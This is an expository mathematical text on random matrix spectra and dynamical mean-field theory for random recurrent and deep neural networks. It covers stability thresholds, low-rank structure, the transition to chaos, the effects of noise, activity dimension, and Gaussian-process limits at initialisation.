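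The spectral radius matters most for recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every time step. A deep network with independently drawn layers applies a new matrix at each layer, so the eigenvalues of any one matrix provide little information about the product of the layers' matrices.

### Stability of a linearised recurrent network

In the recurrent network with $dh/dt = -h + J\phi(h)$, the silent state $h = 0$ is an equilibrium if $\phi$ is the hyperbolic tangent. Close to it, $\phi(h)$ is approximately $h$, and the equation becomes linear:

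$$\frac{dh}{dt} = (J - I)\,h,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A perturbation along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes as $e^{(\lambda - 1)t}$. It dies out if the real part of $\lambda$ is less than one and grows if it is greater. Since the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius $g$, the largest real part is close to $g$, and the silent state of a large network is stable if

$$g < 1.$$

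At $g = 0.9$, the slowest perturbations decay as $e^{-0.1t}$, ten times more slowly than in an isolated neuron. At $g = 1.5$, about 11% of the disc has real part greater than one, so perturbations grow in about 110 directions in a network of 1,000 neurons. Rajan and Abbott (2006) point out in *Eigenvalue Spectra of Random Matrices for Neural Networks* that the eigenvalues with large real parts also give strong clues about the activity of the full nonlinear network, which becomes chaotic in this model.

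In discrete time, a perturbation dies out if $|\lambda|$ is less than one. The disc gives the same threshold, and Doyon and colleagues found this instability just below a gain of one.

Perturbations can grow temporarily even when the network is stable in this sense. The rate at which a perturbation's length changes depends on the symmetric part of the couplings, $(J + J^{T})/2$, whose off-diagonal entries have variance $g^2/2N$. By the semicircle law, its largest eigenvalue is about $\sqrt{2}\,g$, so for gains between 0.71 and 1, some perturbations grow at first, but all eventually decay.

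The linear equation applies only to small perturbations. Wainrib and Touboul (2012) extended the argument to all other states in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds one, so for $g < 1$ the equation linearised at any state has only decaying eigenvectors. They concluded that the silent state is the only equilibrium of a large network.

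A correlation $\rho$ between opposite couplings shifts the critical gain. By the elliptic law, the stability condition in continuous time is $g(1+\rho) < 1$, so $\rho = 0.5$ lowers the critical gain to 0.67 and $\rho = -0.5$ raises it to 2.

The ecologist Robert May published the ecological version in 1972, in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* The model has N species near an equilibrium to which each would return at rate one if it were alone. Any species affects any other with probability $C$, and the strengths of the effects have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The entries of the interaction matrix then have variance $C\sigma^2$, so the disc has radius $\sigma\sqrt{NC}$, and a large ecosystem is almost certainly stable if

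$$\sigma\sqrt{NC} < 1$$

and almost certainly unstable if this quantity is greater than one. Unlike the couplings of the neural network, the interactions do not weaken as N grows, so adding species eventually destabilises the system. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $C = 0.1$, the threshold is about 111 species. Many ecologists had believed that diversity makes an ecosystem more stable, and May's result challenged this.

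The random signs are a weak point of the model. A predator gains from its prey and the prey loses, so in a food web the two matrix entries for a pair of species tend to have opposite signs. A correlation of $-0.5$ between them would raise the threshold fourfold, to about 444 species. There would still be a threshold, provided the interaction strengths stay the same as species are added.

### Which weight distributions the laws cover

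The four laws do not depend on the weights being Gaussian, and this insensitivity to the shape of the distribution is called universality. Tao, Vu and Krishnapur (2008), in *Random matrices*, proved the circular law for independent entries with any common distribution that has mean zero and finite variance. Mathematicians had conjectured this in the 1950s. Mehta confirmed it for complex Gaussian entries in 1967, but the general case took four more decades, partly because the eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can be very sensitive to small changes in its entries. Finite variance is also enough for the semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws and, as Nguyen and O'Rourke showed, for the elliptic law when the entries are real.

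These laws describe proportions, so they would still hold if a few eigenvalues out of thousands lay far outside the disc. Whether that happens is a separate question, and the answer depends on the matrix:

| Quantity | Limit | Condition for convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius, independent entries | $g$ | finite variance |
| Largest singular value, independent entries | $2g$ (square matrix) | finite fourth moment |
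| Largest eigenvalue, symmetric matrix | $2g$ | finite fourth moment |

The fourth moment is the average fourth power of an entry before scaling. Rudelson and Vershynin report that if it is infinite, the largest singular value is unbounded as N grows. *More Limiting Distributions for Eigenvalues of Wigner Matrices* (2022) describes the corresponding condition for symmetric matrices. Bordenave, Chafaï and García-Zelada proved in *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix* (2020) that a finite variance is enough for the spectral radius to converge.

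Bordenave, Caputo and colleagues (2016), in *On the spectral radius of a random matrix*, had earlier given a heuristic reason for the difference. Suppose the probability that an unscaled entry exceeds $t$ in size falls as $t^{-3}$, so that the variance is finite but the fourth moment is not. The largest of the $N^2$ entries is then of order $N^{2/3}$, or $N^{1/6}$ after division by $\sqrt{N}$. One such weight produces a large singular value, because a unit signal at its input neuron alone gives an output at least as large as the weight. A large eigenvalue requires the signal to return and grow again, which takes a closed loop of large weights. In a matrix with independent entries, the few very large weights almost never form such a loop, whereas in a symmetric matrix each one forms a loop with the equal weight in the opposite direction.

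The growth is slow, since $N^{1/6}$ about triples when the width increases a thousandfold. It does not occur for weights that follow the log-normal distribution of real synaptic strengths, which has finite moments of every order. All of these laws would apply if the weights were independent and had their mean subtracted.

### Small entries that create a large eigenvalue

The condition that the mean is zero matters more than the shape. A nonzero mean adds a constant to every weight, and a constant matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. More generally, let the couplings be $J + P$, where $J$ is random as before and

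$$P_{ij} = \frac{m_i n_j}{N}$$

for two fixed vectors $m$ and $n$ with entries of order one. The entries of $P$ are of order $1/N$, smaller than the random ones by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $J + P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$(\lambda I - J)\,v = m\,\frac{n^{T}v}{N}.$$

Multiply both sides by the inverse of $\lambda I - J$, take the inner product with $n$, and divide by $n^{T}v$. For $|\lambda| > g$ the inverse can be expanded in powers of $J$:

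$$1 = \frac{1}{N}\,n^{T}(\lambda I - J)^{-1}m = \frac{n^{T}m}{N\lambda} + \frac{n^{T}Jm}{N\lambda^2} + \frac{n^{T}J^2m}{N\lambda^3} + \cdots$$

The first term is of order one if $m$ and $n$ overlap, because it is a sum of N products divided by N. The second contains $N^2$ products of order $N^{-1/2}$ with random signs. They add up to about $\sqrt{N}$, and dividing by N leaves $N^{-1/2}$. The later terms vanish in the same way, so in the limit

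$$\lambda = \frac{n^{T}m}{N}.$$

If this number is larger than $g$ in absolute value, the matrix has one eigenvalue outside the disc. If it is smaller, the expansion is not valid and no isolated eigenvalue appears. Tao proved this for any fixed number of such additions and for random entries with a finite fourth moment. Tao, Vu and Krishnapur showed that the circular law still holds after adding a low-rank matrix, so the rest of the spectrum does not change.

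In one of Tao's examples, a matrix with $N = 1{,}000$ has random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about $\pm 0.032$. Adding 0.002 to every entry produces an eigenvalue near 2, while the others stay in or near the disc of radius one. The addition has a Frobenius norm of only 2, compared with 31.6 for the random part, but it is concentrated in one direction, while the random part is spread over a thousand. Gradient-based training also makes low-rank changes to weight matrices, so the size of the individual weight changes is a poor guide to their effect.

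A mean weight of $J_0/N$ corresponds to setting all $m_i = 1$ and all $n_j = J_0$, which gives an isolated eigenvalue at $J_0$. In a recurrent network, the silent state therefore becomes unstable when $J_0$ exceeds one, even if $g$ is small. Martorell and colleagues likewise found that a large enough $J_0$ makes the state of zero average activity unstable. If the mean were of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, the isolated eigenvalue would grow as $\sqrt{N}$.

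For symmetric random matrices, the term with $J^2$ no longer vanishes, because it contains the squares $J_{ij}^2$. Tao notes that the isolated eigenvalue moves from $c$, the eigenvalue of the addition alone, to $c + g^2/c$. For $c = 2$ and $g = 1$, it is at 2.5, outside the interval from $-2$ to 2.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, used dynamical mean-field theory to study what such an addition does to a recurrent network of hyperbolic tangent neurons. They found that the activity depends on the random strength $g$ and the structure strength $m^{T}n/N$, which is the isolated eigenvalue just derived. Several established ways of designing networks amount to the same kind of addition. A Hopfield network, for instance, stores patterns as stable states by adding one rank-one matrix to the couplings for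 each pattern.

When the randomness and the structure are both weak, the network is silent. When the structure is strong enough, the network settles into one of two steady states, with average activity along $m$ or in the opposite direction. When the randomness is much stronger than the structure, the activity is chaotic and has no average component along $m$. When the two are comparable, the activity fluctuates chaotically around an average pattern along $m$. Simulations of finite networks agreed well with these predictions.

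The vectors $m$ and $n$ can also affect the network's response to input without creating an isolated eigenvalue. If they are perpendicular, $n^{T}m$ is zero and the added structure does not affect the spontaneous activity. But an external input that overlaps with $n$ still produces activity along $m$, and this activity grows with the overlap. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this to build networks that perform simple tasks, and found that a rank-two addition was enough for a task in which the context determines which of two inputs the network should use.

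## Recurrent networks: from N coupled neurons to one self-consistent neuron

In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied the recurrent network $dh_i/dt = -h_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(h_j)$ with hyperbolic tangent neurons and independent couplings of variance $g^2/N$. The spectrum of $J$ shows that the silent state becomes unstable at $g = 1$, but it doesn't determine the activity that follows, because that activity soon grows large enough for the nonlinearity to matter. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) describes this activity by reducing the $N$ equations to one equation for a typical neuron. Physicists derive it in two ways, and both require the variance to fall as $1/N$.

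### Adding one neuron

The cavity method avoids the dependence between activations and couplings by adding a new neuron to a network that is already running. Zou and Huang (2023) set out the steps in *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks*.

Call the new neuron 0, and draw its incoming couplings $J_{0j}$ and outgoing couplings $J_{j0}$ from the same distribution as the others. Suppose at first that it has no effect on the rest of the network. Its input is then

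$$\eta_0(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{0j}\,\phi_j(t),$$

where the $\phi_j(t)$ are the activations of the original network. These do not depend on the new couplings, so the input is Gaussian with mean zero. Its values at two times have covariance

$$\langle \eta_0(t)\,\eta_0(t')\rangle = g^2 C(t,t'), \qquad C(t,t') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi_j(t)\,\phi_j(t').$$

The theory's order parameter is $C(t,t')$. At equal times it is the mean squared activation, and at different times it measures how closely the network's state at $t$ resembles its state at $t'$.

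In reality the new neuron does affect the others. It adds $J_{k0}\phi_0$ to the input of neuron $k$, which is of order $N^{-1/2}$, and the resulting changes return to neuron 0 through its incoming couplings. Let $R_{jk}$ be the change in neuron $j$'s activation per unit of extra input to neuron $k$. The strength of the returning signal is

$$\sum_{j,k} J_{0j}\,R_{jk}\,J_{k0}.$$

The terms with $j = k$ are the loops through one other neuron, which add up to about $N^{-1/2}$ when the couplings are independent. There are about $N^2$ terms with $j \neq k$, but each is of order $N^{-3/2}$ because $R_{jk}$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$. With random signs, these terms also add up to about $N^{-1/2}$. In the limit, the feedback vanishes and the input to neuron 0 is Gaussian.

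At any fixed time, a disturbance that starts at order $N^{-1/2}$ vanishes as N grows, even in a chaotic network, which amplifies small disturbances. The disturbance eventually grows to order one, but the time this takes increases as the logarithm of N.

Finally, neuron 0 is statistically no different from the rest. The autocorrelation of its output must therefore equal the average over the network, which gives

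$$C(t,t') = \langle \phi(h_0(t))\,\phi(h_0(t'))\rangle.$$

### The path integral and its factor of N

Crisanti and Sompolinsky derive the same result by averaging over all possible trajectories of the network. Once the couplings and the starting state are fixed, only one trajectory satisfies the equations. A delta function for each neuron and moment selects it, and writing these delta functions as Fourier integrals introduces an auxiliary variable $\hat h_i(t)$ for each neuron. The couplings then appear only in the factor

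$$\exp\Big(-i\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\int \hat h_i(t)\,\phi(h_j(t))\,dt\Big).$$

The average of $e^{-iJa}$ over a Gaussian coupling of variance $g^2/N$ is $e^{-g^2a^2/2N}$. Averaging over all the couplings therefore gives

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{g^2}{2N}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\int \hat h_i(t)\,\phi(h_j(t))\,dt\Big]^2\Big) = \exp\Big(-\frac{g^2}{2}\sum_i \iint \hat h_i(t)\,C(t,t')\,\hat h_i(t')\,dt\,dt'\Big).$$

The second form follows by expanding the square and summing over $j$, which turns the product of activations into $N C(t,t')$. The neurons now influence one another only through $C$. For a given $C$, the exponent is a sum of N identical terms, one per neuron, and the whole average becomes

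$$\int \mathcal{D}C\,\mathcal{D}\hat C\; e^{-N\mathcal{L}[C,\hat C]},$$

where $\hat C$ is another auxiliary function, which enforces the definition of $C$, and $\mathcal{L}$ does not depend on N.

The whole exponent is multiplied by N, which makes the integral easy to evaluate when N is large. If $\mathcal{L}$ were an ordinary real function, a value 0.01 above the minimum would reduce the integrand by a factor of $e^{10}$ at $N = 1{,}000$ and $e^{100}$ at $N = 10{,}000$. Similarly, a single stationary point, the saddle point, dominates the path integral, and fluctuations of $C$ around it are of order $N^{-1/2}$. At the saddle point $\hat C$ is zero, and what remains describes one neuron with Gaussian input of covariance $g^2C$.

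If the couplings had variance $g^2N^{-a}$, the coupling term in the exponent would be of order $N^{2-a}$, while the terms for the N separate neurons would still be of order N. At large N, the coupling term would dominate for $a < 1$ and drop out for $a > 1$. Only $a = 1$ makes all the terms of order N. In a spin glass, the same choice makes the energy and the logarithm of the number of configurations both of order N.

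Averaging over the couplings is simpler here than in equilibrium spin-glass theory. Zou and Huang point out that without external perturbations the path integral equals one for every choice of couplings, so one can average it directly. In the equilibrium theory, one must average the logarithm of a random quantity, usually with the replica trick.

### The closed equations

Both derivations lead to the same pair of equations:

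$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \eta(t), \qquad \langle\eta(t)\,\eta(t')\rangle = g^2\,\langle\phi(h(t))\,\phi(h(t'))\rangle.$$

The theory is self-consistent in the sense that a single neuron receives Gaussian noise $\eta$ whose autocorrelation is $g^2$ times that of the neuron's own output. Zou and Huang solve such equations iteratively. They guess $C$, generate many samples of noise with that autocorrelation, calculate the neuron's response to each, and average the responses to obtain a new $C$. They repeat this until $C$ stops changing. In their example, the relative difference between the solution and a simulation of the full network decreased as $N$ grew.

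The original network has no noise, so $\eta$ represents the deterministic input from all the other neurons. Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026), in *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the nonlinearity determines whether one neuron's future can be fully predicted from its past alone. If $\phi$ is the error function, which looks much like the hyperbolic tangent, the neuron's exact past determines its entire future in the large-N limit, even when the network is chaotic. If $\phi$ is the hyperbolic tangent or a rectifier, some uncertainty always remains.

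The difference arises because a stationary Gaussian process is perfectly predictable from its past if its power spectrum falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. An exponential fall is enough. The error function produces one, but the hyperbolic tangent produces a slightly slower fall. Perfect prediction has limited practical use because it requires knowing the past in infinitely fine detail. If a description of the past resolves $p$ components, the forecast remains useful for a time that grows only as $\log p$, so doubling this time requires squaring $p$.

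### What mathematicians have proved

Neither derivation is a proof, because the cavity argument estimates sums by counting powers of N and the path integral treats an integral over functions as if it were an ordinary one. In 2002, Moynot and Samuelides proved the mean-field equations for discrete-time networks with some noise. They used the theory of large deviations, which describes how fast the probability of an atypical outcome falls as a system grows. This probability typically falls as $e^{-NI}$, where the constant $I$ depends on the outcome. This is a rigorous counterpart of the path integral's $e^{-N\mathcal{L}}$.

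Their result also implies that the neurons become independent. Averaged over the draw of the weights, all neurons are interchangeable. By a standard theorem, if averages over interchangeable units converge to fixed values, any fixed number of those units become independent in the limit. Each of these neurons then follows the one-neuron equation with its own independent sample of the noise.

The 2002 theorem does not cover the noiseless, continuous-time network of 1988. It also applies only to a bounded time interval, whereas chaos is a property of long-time behavior. The steady-state predictions, for which physicists let N go to infinity first and then time, therefore rest on their calculation and on simulations.

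### A particle in a potential

In the steady state, the correlation between two moments depends only on the time $\tau$ between them. Let $\Delta(\tau) = \langle h(t)\,h(t+\tau)\rangle$ be the autocorrelation of the preactivation. Its value at zero, $\Delta_0$, is the variance of the preactivation. Multiplying the one-neuron equation at time $t$ by the same equation at time $t+\tau$ and averaging gives

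$$\frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2} = \Delta - g^2 C(\Delta;\Delta_0).$$

Here $C(\Delta;\Delta_0)$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(y)$ over two Gaussian variables with variance $\Delta_0$ and covariance $\Delta$. It is an ordinary function of two numbers, so the right-hand side is minus the slope of a potential:

$$V(\Delta;\Delta_0) = -\frac{\Delta^2}{2} + g^2\int_0^{\Delta} C(u;\Delta_0)\,du.$$

This is Newton's equation for a particle at position $\Delta$, with $\tau$ as time. The particle starts at rest at $\Delta_0$, because an autocorrelation is symmetric and this one is smooth at $\tau = 0$. Unlike in ordinary mechanics, the starting point also determines the shape of the potential.

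For $g < 1$, the only solution is $\Delta_0 = 0$, and the network is silent. For $g > 1$, there is a family of solutions. In one, the particle starts at the bottom of a valley and stays there, so $\Delta$ is constant and every neuron has settled at a fixed, nonzero value. In others, the particle rolls back and forth and the activity is periodic. For one special value of $\Delta_0$, the particle has exactly enough energy to climb the hill at $\Delta = 0$, but takes an infinite time to reach the top. The autocorrelation then decays to zero, so the network gradually loses all resemblance to its earlier states.

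### Why the network becomes chaotic

To find out which of these solutions a real network approaches, Crisanti and Sompolinsky consider two copies of the network with the same couplings and follow the differences between them. If the activity is steady or periodic, some of these differences grow, so these solutions are unstable. For the steady solution, random matrix theory gives the same answer. A small disturbance evolves according to the couplings $J_{ij}\phi'(h_j)$, whose eigenvalues fill a disc of radius $g\sqrt{\langle\phi'^2\rangle}$, where the average is over neurons. This radius is greater than one for $g > 1$, so some disturbances grow. Just above $g = 1$, the number of these unstable equilibria grows roughly as $e^{(g-1)^2N}$, according to *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*. At $g = 1.1$, the exponent is 10 for a thousand neurons and 100 for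 ten thousand.

Only the decaying solution is a stable attractor for $g > 1$. The individual trajectories are unstable, but their statistics are stable. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, so their distance grows as $e^{\lambda t}$. It follows from an equation that has the form of Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics:

$$\Big[-\frac{d^2}{d\tau^2} - V''(\Delta(\tau))\Big]\psi(\tau) = \varepsilon\,\psi(\tau), \qquad \lambda = -1 + \sqrt{1-\varepsilon_0},$$

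where $V''$ is the second derivative of the potential with respect to $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon_0$ is the lowest possible value of $\varepsilon$.

We can show that $\lambda$ is positive without solving this equation. Differentiating the particle's equation of motion shows that $\psi = d\Delta/d\tau$ is a solution with $\varepsilon = 0$. This solution changes sign because $\Delta$ rises before $\tau = 0$ and falls afterwards. The lowest solution of a Schrödinger equation never changes sign, so there must be another solution with $\varepsilon_0 < 0$, which makes $\lambda$ positive. In the silent state $V''$ is $g^2-1$, and the formula gives $\lambda = g-1$, which matches the value obtained from the spectrum of the couplings.

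Just above the transition, Crisanti and Sompolinsky obtain

$$\Delta(\tau) \approx \frac{g-1}{\cosh\big((g-1)\tau/\sqrt{3}\big)}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{(g-1)^2}{2}.$$

Both the variance and the Lyapunov exponent start from zero, so chaos sets in gradually. At $g = 1.1$, the variance of the preactivations is about 0.1 and the correlations fade over about 17 neuronal time constants. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.005, so two nearby trajectories take about 200 time constants to separate by a factor of $e$. At $g = 1.2$, the variance is about 0.2, the correlations fade over about 9 time constants, and the trajectories take about 50 time constants to separate by the same factor. For very large $g$, the exponent grows as the logarithm of $g$, while the correlation time remains finite.

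### Nonlinearities that change the transition

These results are for the hyperbolic tangent, which theorists have often taken as representative of all odd, saturating functions. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* shows that it is not. The paper studies the family

$$\phi(x) = \tanh x + \epsilon\tanh^3 x.$$

All these functions have slope one at zero, so the silent state always becomes unstable at $g = 1$. But they curve differently, and for weak activity the variance $\Delta_0$ of a chaotic state satisfies

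$$g^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + \phi'''(0)\,\Delta_0}.$$

For the hyperbolic tangent, the third derivative $\phi'''(0)$ is $-2$, so activity requires $g > 1$. In the family above, $\phi'''(0)$ is $-2 + 6\epsilon$, which is positive for $\epsilon > 1/3$. The slope of $\phi$ then increases away from zero, so moderately active neurons respond more strongly to changes in their input than silent ones. Chaotic activity can therefore persist at values of $g$ where the silent state is still stable.

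For $\epsilon = 1$, this happens between $g = 0.866$ and $g = 1$. At the lower end, the chaotic state appears suddenly, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. In a simulation of 4,000 neurons at $g = 0.92$, the network returned to chaos after all preactivations were shrunk to slightly more than 48% of their values, but it fell silent when they were shrunk slightly further. The eigenvalues of $J$ predict the value of $g$ at which silence becomes unstable, but not the lower value at which chaos becomes possible.

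Saturation itself is not necessary for chaos. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026), in *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, study functions that equal $x$ near zero and grow as $|x|^p$ for large inputs, with $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{(1+\beta^2x^2)^{(1-p)/2}}.$$

The function $f$ saturates for $p = 0$ and is linear for $p = 1$. Without noise, chaos begins at $g = 1$ for every $p$ below one. Just above the transition, the variance of the activity is inversely proportional to $|f'''(0)| = 3(1-p)\beta^2$, so it is twice as large for $p = 1/2$ as for $p = 0$. If $f$ grows more slowly than linearly, the activity stays finite.

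The transition also occurs in networks closer to biology. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), earlier work found it in networks with several subpopulations and randomly missing connections. That work also found a transition to chaos in networks of spiking neurons if the synapses are slow compared with the average interval between spikes.

### Noise separates instability from chaos

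Real neurons also receive fluctuating input from outside the network. In the mean-field equations, the autocorrelation of this input is added to that of $\eta$. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* shows that white noise, which is uncorrelated in time, delays chaos and splits the transition in two. Above the first threshold, small disturbances grow temporarily, but two copies of the network with the same couplings and noise still converge. Chaos begins only at a second, higher threshold.

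Mato and colleagues calculated both thresholds for weak noise. Let $D_0$ be the integrated strength of the noise, and measure time in neuronal time constants. The critical gains are then

$$g_{\text{unstable}}^2 \approx 1 + 1.24\sqrt{|f'''(0)|\,D_0}, \qquad g_{\text{chaos}}^2 \approx 1 + 1.86\sqrt{|f'''(0)|\,D_0}.$$

For the hyperbolic tangent and $D_0 = 0.01$, the thresholds are about 1.08 and 1.12. Noise this weak would make the preactivation of an isolated neuron fluctuate by about 0.1, but it has a noticeable effect on the thresholds because $D_0$ enters through a square root.

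Noise also limits the network's memory. Without noise, the correlation time becomes infinite at $g = 1$. With noise, it has a finite maximum, which for weak noise occurs at the threshold of chaos and is proportional to $1/\sqrt{D_0}$. For the hyperbolic tangent, this maximum is about 9 time constants at $D_0 = 0.01$ and would be about 93 at $D_0 = 0.0001$. The same scaling holds for noise with a finite correlation time if the noise is weak enough. But if each neuron instead receives a constant random input, the two thresholds coincide and the correlation time diverges there.

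### Connections that are correlated in both directions

So far, the coupling from $i$ to $j$ has been independent of the coupling from $j$ to $i$. If the two have correlation $\rho$, the feedback in the cavity argument no longer vanishes. In the sum of $J_{0j}R_{jj}J_{j0}$ over N neurons, each product of couplings now has mean $\rho g^2/N$, so the sum is of order one. The equation for a typical neuron becomes

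$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \eta(t) + \rho g^2\int_0^t R(t,s)\,\phi(h(s))\,ds,$$

where $R(t,s)$ is the average response of a neuron's activation at time $t$ to a small extra input at time $s$. The new term is a memory of the neuron's own past, which returns through all the other neurons. It reinforces past activity if $\rho$ is positive and opposes it if $\rho$ is negative.

The theory now has two order parameters, $C$ and $R$, which must be solved for together. The preactivation is no longer exactly Gaussian, because the memory term contains the nonlinear function $\phi$. Zou and Huang note that the equations generally have no closed-form solution and must be solved numerically.

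The instability of the silent state is an exception, because near silence $\phi(h)$ is approximately $h$. Let $R$ now stand for the total response to a small constant input. A neuron with a constant extra input of one also receives feedback of $\rho g^2R$ times its own output $R$, so $R = 1 + \rho g^2R^2$. Noise of variance $g^2\Delta$ then produces preactivations of variance $R^2g^2\Delta$, and weak activity can maintain itself when $gR = 1$. Inserting $R = 1/g$ in the first equation gives

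$$g(1+\rho) = 1.$$

The elliptic law gives the same threshold. When $\rho = 0.5$, positive feedback makes a neuron's response at this threshold 1.5 times that of an isolated neuron.

### Weak correlations and the dimension of the activity

The one-neuron theory treats neurons as independent, which is exact only in the large-$N$ limit. In a finite network, two neurons are correlated because they share inputs and influence each other directly and through the rest of the network. *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks* (Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar, 2022) calculates these correlations by adding two neurons instead of one in the cavity argument. The covariance between two neurons is typically of order $N^{-1/2}$.

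Such small covariances still matter, because there are about $N^2$ of them. They determine the effective dimension of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that account for most of its variance. If all neurons have the same variance and two neurons typically have a correlation of size $r$, the dimension is

$$\frac{N}{1 + Nr^2}.$$

Since $r$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$, the term $Nr^2$ does not vanish as N grows. In a network of 10,000 neurons, correlations of only 0.03 would reduce the dimension to 1,000.

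Clark and colleagues found that, when the couplings are independent, the dimension is proportional to N but always a small fraction of it. In the hyperbolic tangent network, it increases with the coupling strength $g$ but never exceeds 6.02% of N for the preactivations or 12.6% for the activations.

Close to the transition, the fraction is about $(g-1)^3/4.27$. For 10,000 neurons at $g = 1.2$, this gives about 19 dimensions. For the same network, about 400 eigenvalues of the coupling matrix have real parts greater than one, so small disturbances of the silent state grow in about 400 directions. Most of these directions contribute little to the eventual chaotic activity.

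The shared patterns also change more slowly than the activity of individual neurons. Near the transition, the correlation time of a single neuron is proportional to $1/(g-1)$, but correlations between neurons persist for a time proportional to $1/(g-1)^2$. A recording from one neuron would not show this slower timescale.

Path integrals can also be used to calculate these correlations. In a 2025 paper, Mato and colleagues studied networks with a constant random input to each neuron and derived the statistics of the correlations from the large-N saddle point, including the $1/N$ corrections. In a 2026 paper, they related the dimension to the correlation time $\tau_{\text{corr}}$, measured in neuronal time constants. For the slowest fluctuations, the dimension divided by N equals $1/\tau_{\text{corr}}^4$. With weak noise, the correlation time is longest at the threshold of chaos, so the slow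 activity has its lowest dimension there.

### Learning that brings chaos to an end

Mean-field theory can also handle some of the dependent weights produced by learning, if the learned part of the couplings is simple enough. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) considers a network with fixed random couplings and one output, $y = \sum_i w_i\phi(h_i)$, which is fed back to every neuron through fixed random weights. Only the output weights $w_i$ learn, and they change slowly, at a rate proportional to the difference between the output and a constant target.

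The feedback adds a rank-one matrix to the couplings. Both the feedback weights and the learned output weights are of order $N^{-1/2}$, so the entries of this matrix are of order $1/N$. The learned weights align with the activity, so the output is of order $\sqrt{N}$ and each neuron receives an extra input of order one, comparable to the input from the random couplings.

Because learning is slow, the output is almost constant over the time in which the neurons fluctuate. With feedback weights of variance $1/N$, the equation for the autocorrelation becomes

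$$\frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2} = \Delta - g^2C(\Delta;\Delta_0) - \hat y^2, \qquad \hat y = \frac{y}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Learning therefore slowly tilts the potential. At first, the particle still rolls from $\Delta_0$ towards a hilltop, but the hilltop moves from zero to a positive value. Part of each neuron's activity is then constant, and the rest remains chaotic. As $\hat y$ grows, the valley between the starting point and the hilltop becomes narrower and shallower until it disappears. The fluctuations stop, and the network settles into a steady state. The condition for this is

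$$g^2\langle\phi'(h)^2\rangle = 1,$$

the point at which the disc of eigenvalues for disturbances of the steady state has shrunk to radius one.

At $g = 1.3$, chaos ends when $\hat y$ reaches about 0.2, or an output of about 6 for 1,000 neurons and 20 for 10,000. Ending chaos requires a larger output when the gain is larger. The learning rate does not affect this critical output, but it determines how long the network takes to reach it. Vaidya found that the predicted course of learning agreed quantitatively with simulations. The calculation assumes a constant target and learning much slower than the neurons' dynamics, so that a steady-state theory applies at every stage of training.

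## Deep networks at initialisation: signals and gradients through many layers

The single-neuron calculation applies to a deep network one layer at a time, because each layer has its own independent weights. With a weight variance of $g^2/N$, the result doesn't depend on the width, but a small error in the gain $g$ compounds from layer to layer.

### The size of a signal

Let $q^\ell$ be the mean squared preactivation in layer $\ell$. By the single-neuron calculation, it equals $g^2$ times the mean squared activation of the previous layer, plus the bias variance $\sigma_b^2$. If the previous layer is wide, its preactivations have a Gaussian distribution across neurons, with variance $q^{\ell-1}$. An average over its neurons then becomes an average over one standard Gaussian variable $z$:

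$$q^\ell = g^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(\sqrt{q^{\ell-1}}\,z\big)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2.$$

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, used this recursion to study hyperbolic tangent networks. Its predictions agreed well with simulations of single networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. The value of $q^\ell$ settles quickly, often within four layers, at a fixed point $q^*$ that does not depend on the input. Without biases, $q^*$ is zero for $g < 1$, so every signal dies out. For $g > 1$, small signals grow and large ones shrink until they reach the same positive $q^*$. With biases, $q^*$ is positive for any gain, because the biases add to $q^\ell$ at every layer.

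### The similarity of two signals

A useful network must also keep different inputs apart. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, let $q_{ab}^\ell$ be the average over neurons of the product of their preactivations, $h_i^\ell(a)\,h_i^\ell(b)$. Both inputs pass through the same weights, so the products of different weights average to zero as before, and

$$q_{ab}^\ell = g^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(u_a)\,\phi(u_b)\right] + \sigma_b^2.$$

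Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance are those of the previous layer. The correlation $c^\ell = q_{ab}^\ell/\sqrt{q_{aa}^\ell q_{bb}^\ell}$ measures how similar the two signals are. A correlation of one is always a fixed point, since identical inputs stay identical. Poole and colleagues found that correlations typically take about 20 layers to settle, much longer than the signal sizes take.

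### The untrained network as a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean and covariance function, or kernel, describe it completely. In the 1990s Neal showed that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer's width $N$ grows. The output is a sum of independent terms, one per hidden neuron, so the central limit theorem applies when the output weights have variance proportional to $1/N$.

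With more hidden layers, the terms are no longer independent at finite width. All neurons in the second hidden layer receive the same activations from the first, so if those activations are large, the second-layer preactivations all tend to be large. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by taking the widths to infinity one at a time, starting nearest the input. Each layer then receives signals from a layer that is already exactly Gaussian.

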